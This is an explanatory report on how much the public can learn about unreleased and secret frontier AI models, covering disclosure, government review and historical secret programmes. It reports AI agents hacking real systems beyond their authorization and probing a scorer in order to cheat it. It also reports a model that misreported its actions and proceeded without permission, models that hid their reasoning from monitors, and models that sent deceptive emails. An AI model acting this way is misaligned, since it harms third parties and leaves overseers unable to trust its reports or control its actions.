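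But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the hidden model. It did most of the work, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and given some of the models far more computing power for reasoning than its customers can get. About 700 agents (copies of a model that each work on a task) joined the attack and shared what they learned. With the same advantages, a public model might also have done much more than its ordinary users would expect.

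OpenAI's first account of why the models attacked was incomplete too. On July 21 the company said the models were trying to get the test's answers. METR later found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. A model that tries to deceive the scorer could make a developer's record of the model's abilities wrong, even if the developer publishes everything.

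### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the models' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more from METR's later study of research speed.

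The limits on what METR could investigate mattered more than the redactions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted the study to the week of the attack. METR gives the permitted dates as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records it reviewed were from July 7 or later. Either way, METR could not investigate the events of May or how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore relies largely on OpenAI's account of who noticed what in May and June.

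METR needs good relationships with companies, and it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Hugging Face published details sooner than OpenAI. Within days of the admission, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information from OpenAI. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures. When OpenAI's full report came out four weeks later, Forlini noted that it still omitted the exact instructions the company had given the models. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how much of the behavior came from the models and how much from OpenAI's test setup.

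In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, in incidents the Indian Express describes as smaller. Several companies' models may have become good enough at hacking at about the same time. OpenAI's admission may also have led other companies to search their records, or made it less embarrassing to report what they found. If so, there may still be older, unnoticed incidents in the records of companies that haven't looked.

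### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the details in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October.

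Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Astra had become better at finishing complex tasks, but was less reliable when reporting what it had done and sometimes carried on with a task without asking for the user's permission. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report didn't identify the tests. Without their names or scores, outsiders can't tell how much worse Astra did.

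OpenAI withheld Astra because it was worried about how the model itself behaved, while Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was worried about what people might do with it. The public learned much more about Mythos, because Anthropic published a system card for it, while the news about Astra consisted mostly of a few remarks to a newspaper. A decision to withhold a model is therefore a poor guide to how much its developer will disclose, or even to how capable the model is.

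OpenAI also had less choice about disclosing Astra's existence than it had with the research prototype. People were expecting Astra's release, so they would have noticed if it never came and might have assumed something worse than the truth. The theory of unravelling predicts disclosure in this situation, but not for the prototype, which nobody outside the company was waiting for. After shelving Astra, OpenAI still planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

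### The dismissal of three researchers

A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling confidential information, including by passing some of it to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not publicly identify the information or the organisation.

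The researchers gave their side on October 8. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said he had been told that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three wrote to the company's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

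OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It also said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but didn't explain it because it generally keeps employment matters private. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

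The public record doesn't show which account is correct. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of the company's track record, but those people hadn't seen the evidence either. The two accounts could also describe the same act, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule by giving a safety group information it needed for its work.

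The dismissals probably make it harder to learn about unreleased models, even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason for each one. Outside investigators depend on employees who can explain the data and point out what is missing. Employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs without a public explanation of exactly what they shared, so they have good reason to share less than the rules allow.

### What unnamed staff told Axios

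On November 24 Axios reported on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen sources. Some of the models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The sources described tests in which the models were difficult, and at times impossible, to control. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the unreleased models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

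Some staff thought the companies could still fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first and no longer understood how serious the risks were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the claims about the models in its quoted reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a commercial cost. It had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

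More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and makes it very unlikely that the story was invented or came from one person's grudge. But many of those sources could have heard about the same few tests from colleagues without seeing a model deceive its monitors firsthand. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a reporter than people who aren't, so the report can't show how common the alarm is among staff.

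"Far more capable" is the hardest part to assess, because it could mean a lead of two months or a year. The best public evidence for it is the mathematical proofs that unreleased models have helped to produce, which outsiders can check. Outsiders can't check the claims about deception, because only the companies have the test records.

The report also bears on the marketing charge. If frightening stories about secret models were reliably good for business, investors should welcome them, but IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price in premarket trading on the day the report came out. This is very weak evidence, since the shares could have fallen for other reasons. Still, stories about models that their makers can't control are an odd way to attract customers, and they may invite regulation. The charge is more plausible when a company announces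 a powerful model that it controls and plans to sell.

### Which cases reach the public

These cases prove that companies have had models with important abilities that the public didn't know about. They can't show how common such models are, because a case has to become public before anyone can count it.

Suppose one company has a single serious incident in a year, with a 90% chance that the public finds out, and another has five, each with a 10% chance. On average, the public would learn of 0.9 incidents at the first company and 0.5 at the second, so the second would look safer despite having five times as many incidents.

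Something like this probably affects the real record. Nearly all of the evidence here concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, which attract a lot of press attention, have employees who criticize them under their own names and have given METR access. Companies that publish little and whose staff rarely speak to reporters hardly appear. US Representative Suhas Subramanyam similarly told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

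Government agencies and covert projects are even less likely to come to light this way. Anthropic's draft blog post leaked while the company was preparing to announce a product, and a covert project has no announcement to prepare. Its staff could also face much worse than dismissal for speaking publicly. A break-in could still reveal that someone had a powerful model, but not necessarily who. When Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, it could say only that unknown AI agents were responsible. The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's because OpenAI traced the activity to its own models and admitted it.

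## Government records: buying, testing and classifying AI

No government is publicly known to be training a frontier model itself. US government documents mostly describe agencies buying companies' models, testing them, and running them on classified networks. These documents show what the government chooses to acknowledge, but agencies can leave out secret work, so the absence of other projects is very weak evidence that none exist.

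### State laboratories that have trained large models

Falcon 180B is probably the closest a state body has openly come to the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released it for anyone to download in September 2023. The institute used Amazon's cloud computers to train the model, which has 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts the training compute at about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That may have been enough to put it in Epoch AI's top ten at the time, though it was less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier.

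In China, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed non-profit laboratory, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, but it used only some of them for each token, so the comparison overstates the difference between the two models. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now build China's leading models. In the United States, even the government's Genesis Mission relies on private firms for its AI tools.

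Falcon and Wu Dao brought their sponsors prestige, so they reveal little about what a state does when it wants secrecy. The public record doesn't show whether the American or Chinese armed forces or intelligence agencies have trained large models of their own, and governments have hidden big technical programmes before.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, agreed to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Venado then moved to a classified network, and on August 28 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the machine was running o3. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

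OpenAI almost certainly let a copy of o3, one of its most valuable closed models, leave its own servers. Los Alamos National Laboratory described the plan beforehand as installing the models on Venado, and o3 runs on Venado's own chips, which requires a copy of the weights there. The announcement doesn't mention a transfer of the weights.

By the time of the laboratory's announcement, anyone with a subscription could use a newer model than the weapons scientists had on Venado. OpenAI had released o3 in April and its successor, GPT-5, three weeks before the announcement. Outsiders can test the public o3 to estimate what the classified copy could do, but they can't tell how much access to classified data or weapons software improved it, or whether OpenAI changed its safeguards, as Anthropic did when it made Claude Gov refuse less often.

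Venado's size also helps explain why the laboratory would want a model that a company has already trained. The machine has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each about as powerful as an H100. At 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, they would need about three years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Venado can run a finished model, but it is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

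### What the federal inventories leave out

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, requires American civilian agencies to compile an inventory of how they use AI every year and publish it as far as the law allows. An entry typically describes the system's purpose, how far along it is, and whether the agency built or bought it. The entries cover uses rather than models and don't have to include capability test results.

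The order covers only uses that are neither classified nor sensitive. It excludes national security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence, military command and weapons. It also excludes AI research and development and AI built into common commercial products such as word processors. Guidance from the White House budget office in 2025 kept the annual inventory but exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses.

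A secret frontier model would therefore be missing from the inventories for at least two reasons: it would probably be part of a national security system, and training it would count as research. Its absence is almost no evidence that no such model exists. The plutonium work on Venado also falls outside the inventories, and the public knows about it because the laboratory issued a press release.

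### The executive order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government set up a way to examine companies' models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
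2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

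Developers don't have to take part, and the order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who said Trump delayed signing that version after the industry objected.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. Release to partners can come much earlier, as with Mythos, so the government could see a model well before the public does.

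The process also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify even if it could help someone design a biological virus.

The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require officials to tell the public which models they have designated or why. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government would have some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

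### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to review a draft of the voluntary framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Only the companies that might take part would know the details. It was unclear whether officials wanted to protect national security, wanted to avoid outside criticism, or had some other reason.

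Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said neither condition had a clear definition. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who used them. Companies should reportedly submit models that are nearly ready to launch rather than early versions.

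A review of a nearly finished model would miss much of the period when staff use it internally. Anthropic's staff, for example, had been using Mythos for six weeks when the company announced it. The research prototype that broke into Hugging Face would not have been reviewed at all, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The framework would also reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the review. If so, it is one of the few government measures that apply to internal use, but the limit would last at most 30 days and would start after staff had already used the model.

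Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, including the Chinese models that, as Nolan notes, worry Washington most. Some open-weight developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. American agencies can download and test the Chinese models without anyone's cooperation, but only after their public release.

### Which parts need to be secret

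There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Models might memorize the answers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Publishing a realistic hacking test could also help attackers, because it might use a flaw that nobody has fixed yet or copy a method that American spies use.

These reasons don't justify hiding the whole framework. The government could publish who decides, what kinds of ability count, what happens to a model that qualifies, and how many models it has reviewed, without revealing any test questions. Publishing the exact threshold is harder to justify, but a general description would give developers little to exploit.

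Publishing the rules would also make it easier to interpret a company's silence about government review. When a company releases a strong model without mentioning a review, it may never have submitted the model, the NSA may have judged the model below the threshold, or the government may have examined it and asked for changes. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, and outsiders currently can't tell which one occurred.

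Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies can read it. US Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question the agency's decisions, and she is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set up such a system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, dislikes the secrecy because he expects it to produce arbitrary rules that amount to licensing.

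A civilian body would also avoid a conflict of interest. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds software flaws is useful for both jobs. The agency might handle this well, but the public could not check. But the NSA probably has more expertise in advanced hacking than any civilian office, so excluding it entirely could make the tests worse. Having a civilian agency publish the rules and results while the NSA writes some of the secret tests seems better than giving the NSA full control or no role.

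Civilian testers have published useful findings. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported embarrassing results from its own testing. Nolan writes that the institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July 2026, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute acknowledged that it had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. The public might never have learned this if the tests had been classified.

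### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. It did so through an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a license for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered Mythos and Fable, and giving any foreign person access counted as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic. The law firm called this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

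The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and that day Anthropic announced that it was disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no detailed explanation of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too.

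Outsiders can't judge who was right, because Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

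The department lifted the controls within weeks, after Anthropic worked with it on a security review. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who shouldn't have them.

The episode shows that the American government can take a leading commercial model off the market within hours without passing a new law. Such a restriction can also widen the gap between the models a developer uses internally and those available to the public. The terms Anthropic described would not have stopped its American employees from using the models while customers had no access.

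The public found out because a product with hundreds of millions of users disappeared. The government doesn't normally publish is-informed letters. If it sent one about a model that no customer had used, the company might have no reason to mention it, and outsiders would see only that the company hadn't released anything.

### Warnings about unpublished discoveries

In December 2026, governments asked people to act on AI findings that almost nobody could inspect. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but didn't name the companies, the encryption methods or the models.

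The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two messages are compatible, though readers had to infer this. A weakness can be serious for secrets that must last decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk.

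The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid, and that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't identify the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. His confirmation adds some weight because he had presumably seen more than the public had, but it isn't clear that British experts had checked the work independently.

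Different audiences learned very different amounts:

| Audience | What it is known to have received |
|---|---|
| The NSA | Private disclosures from the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Word of the discovery through classified channels |
| Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company | A briefing it couldn't fully describe |
| Operators of sensitive US networks | A list of encryption methods to remove, with no claim that anyone had broken them |
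| The public | A warning, and advice to upgrade |

Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* cites an NBC News report in which an unnamed source said OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in two common forms of elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most secure web connections. The source said RSA, the other main method, was unaffected, but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.

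The NSA's guidance fits the NBC report better. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance recommends a large version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't upgrade yet, which would be odd advice if the agency believed the discovery had broken RSA. Prince may just have been cautious. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The attempt at secrecy therefore only partly succeeded, because advice specific enough to be useful also reveals where the weakness is.

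Anthropic handled another discovery very differently that same week. On November 30 it published research on a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum standards, after showing the work to outside cryptographers and the government. Because the papers were public, experts could explain why the attack posed no practical danger, and critics could say that Anthropic had caused needless alarm. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official told reporters the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. Many people had already confused the two.

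Secrecy is easier to defend for the unpublished discovery than for the framework. Upgrading the world's encryption takes years, and a published method could help attackers during that time. Spies are also collecting encrypted messages now, hoping to read them later, and an upgrade can't protect messages they have already copied.

This secrecy prevents anyone outside a small group from judging how urgent the problem is. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. That advice makes sense even if the discovery turns out to be minor, because organisations already needed to prepare for quantum computers. If the government had asked for something expensive with no other benefit, organisations would have had much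 less reason to act on its word without evidence.

Companies can sometimes prove that they have a new way to break encryption without revealing the method. For example, outsiders could choose a test key that no known method can crack, and the company could crack it. This wouldn't work if the new method only reduced the time for an attack from billions of years to thousands. The public would then have to wait for the company to publish the method, which it could safely do once most systems had upgraded.

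### What outsiders can see in China

Several of China's leading companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test the models freely. But outsiders can't tell from the weights who is using a model. An army can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers without telling anyone, even the developer. Renting a closed model requires an account or a contract with its developer, which leaves at least some record.

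Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's leading research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. The evidence was a paper the researchers had published themselves. Meta said that its license prohibited military use, but it had no way to stop or even detect such a download. In the publicly known cases, American and Chinese security institutions have both adapted models that companies built.

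Outsiders lack different information about the United States and China. Los Alamos named its supplier, model and machine, but the weights of the model, OpenAI's o3, are secret, and outsiders can test it only through OpenAI's service. In China, outsiders can examine DeepSeek's published weights in detail but usually can't tell which parts of the state use them or for what. The published weights also show only the minimum capability available to the Chinese state. A military laboratory could train a downloaded model further on secret data, and a company could keep a stronger version for itself or for the government.

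The public therefore knows less about the Chinese government's use of AI than about Chinese commercial models, but this doesn't show that China has more to hide than the United States. American agencies publish inventories of their AI use, answer questions in Congress and are covered by reporters with anonymous sources in government, so more of what they do becomes public.

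## What past secret programmes show

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a covert frontier AI project. The nearest case is the research model that outsiders first heard of after it broke into Hugging Face, but it belonged to a well-known company. We have to look at other fields to see how long state secrets about technology last and how they end.

| Secret | When insiders had it | How outsiders first learned | When insiders admitted it |
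|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography (Britain) | 1970 as an idea, 1973 as a workable method | Independent discovery, 1976–77 | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | By 1974 | Independent discovery, published in 1990 | About 1992 |
| The atomic bomb project (United States and Britain) | Physicists had largely stopped publishing by late 1940 | Soviet spies in 1941, a Soviet physicist in 1942 | 1945 |
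| The expanded biological weapons programme (Soviet Union) | Approved in late 1971 | A suspicious accident in 1979, a defector in 1989 | 1992 |

### Two secrets about codes

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes bank couriers racing across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases. In a secret paper in January 1970, James Ellis of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proved that people didn't need to share a key first, though most cryptographers thought they did. According to Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he got the idea from a wartime telephone company report describing how the person receiving a call could hide the speech by adding noise to the line, then subtract the noise to hear it.

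His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and gives everyone the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. If the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient, who knows the primes, can raise 18 to the fifth power and divide by 7, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. An eavesdropper would have to work out the primes from N, which is easy for 35 but impractical when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

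Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published essentially Cocks's method in April 1977, nearly three and a half years after his paper. Outsiders believed that the academics were first. The method was now public, so for the next 20 years GCHQ was hiding only its own part in the history. According to Singh, the agency was about to announce its earlier discovery in 1987 but became cautious again when a retired intelligence officer published embarrassing memoirs. It announced the discovery in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

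Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. He seems wrong to say that the agency didn't see it as a way to avoid distributing keys. Ellis begins his account with the armed forces' trouble managing their keys, and Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, says the cost of distributing keys prompted the work. Schneier is more convincing when he says that GCHQ missed digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message. Businesses need to deal with strangers, which soldiers rarely do. Secrecy kept the idea from people who had other uses for it. The delay may not have harmed the public much, though, because computing was still expensive and the web didn't exist.

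The second secret lasted longer. Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. The team already knew about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built DES to resist it. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Inside the cipher, each message is mixed with the same secret key, and comparing the two cancels the key out:

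(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are parts of the two messages, k is part of the key, and ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. The attacker can work out the key by tracking how these differences pass through the cipher for a huge number of message pairs.

IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that they kept quiet after talks with the NSA. Publishing the reasons would have revealed the attack and weakened an American advantage over other countries. Like Milgrom's skeptical buyer, many outsiders assumed the worst and suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness, or "trap door", when it was actually hiding a strength.

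Coppersmith had a reason to defend his own design, but outside work supports him. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack independently, estimated that breaking DES with it would take about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages encrypted on the target's own machine, which is hardly practical. Researchers had also worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying the published cipher, so the product itself contained clues to the secret.

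Another academic published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon followed. Shortly before their book went to press, Coppersmith revealed that IBM had known about the method all along. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* says it was kept secret for 18 years. During that time, designers elsewhere worked without knowing about the attack. Academics later used it against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Anyone who trusted a cipher like FEAL in the 1980s would have been vulnerable to the few people who already knew the attack.

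### Silence in the physics journals

In spring 1939 a group of physicists who feared an atomic bomb tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. This self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Researchers in California discovered plutonium in December 1940, and Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details stayed out of print until after the war. The journal *Physical Review* published its withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

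In 1940, Georgy Flyorov co-discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split without an outside trigger. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of some recent foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical article, says he noticed that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one too. Nobody in America had responded to his own discovery either. Ptak, a science bookseller, quotes a Soviet insider's later claim that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets, but he got the claim from another author's book.

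The story is true, but Flyorov wasn't Stalin's only source. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet spies reported the British and American effort soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Until then, the Soviets had assumed that nobody could build such a bomb in the foreseeable future. An archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, says that Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 because of both urging from scientists and intelligence reports.

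The censorship wasn't secret. TIME reported during the war that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship, and that *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was coming out once a month instead of twice. Flyorov's clue was more specific than a general shortage of papers, which could have arisen because the war had pulled physicists into work on other weapons. He noticed that an exciting subject had vanished, along with the people who should have been writing about it.

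Silence is stronger evidence of a secret project when it would rarely occur otherwise. Suppose Flyorov initially thought there was a 10% chance of a secret bomb project. If the field would go quiet 90% of the time with a project and only 5% of the time without one, the silence raises his estimate to 67%. But if the field would go quiet 80% of the time without a project, his estimate rises only to 11%.

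AI today is much closer to the second situation. The leading companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a missing paper is almost no evidence of a government project. A better sign would be several specialists in one promising area all ceasing to publish, speak at conferences or change jobs publicly, though they might just have joined a secretive startup.

The censorship probably did little harm to physics, because most of the people who could have used the papers were at war or already working on the project. It did alert at least one capable outsider, Flyorov. But the editors were worried about German scientists, and it's hard to say they should have published papers that could help those scientists in order to avoid alerting him.

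### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In late 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, a few months before it signed a treaty banning such weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty had no provision for inspections.

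An accident gave outsiders their first big clue. In April 1979 people in the city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax, after maintenance staff at a military plant failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. According to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October. As more details came out, American analysts went back to their satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks near the plant, which they had not known to look for before the reports.

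Experts argued about this evidence for more than a decade. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review it, and he doubted that anthrax had leaked. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after Russia let him investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. His team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

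Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed much more than the accident had. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

Foreign governments knew the outline of the secret programme more than two years before their own citizens did. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in spring 1990 but asked to settle the matter quietly, and they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992. The Spectator (1993) wrote that no British newspaper or magazine had previously named Pasechnik.

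A presentation from CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, describes layers of cover stories that helped keep the programme secret despite its many staff. Staff at an institute might hear that it did civilian research or, if they had a higher clearance, that it did defensive work. At one virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Some others must have guessed, and one senior scientist said they would have had to be very naive not to.

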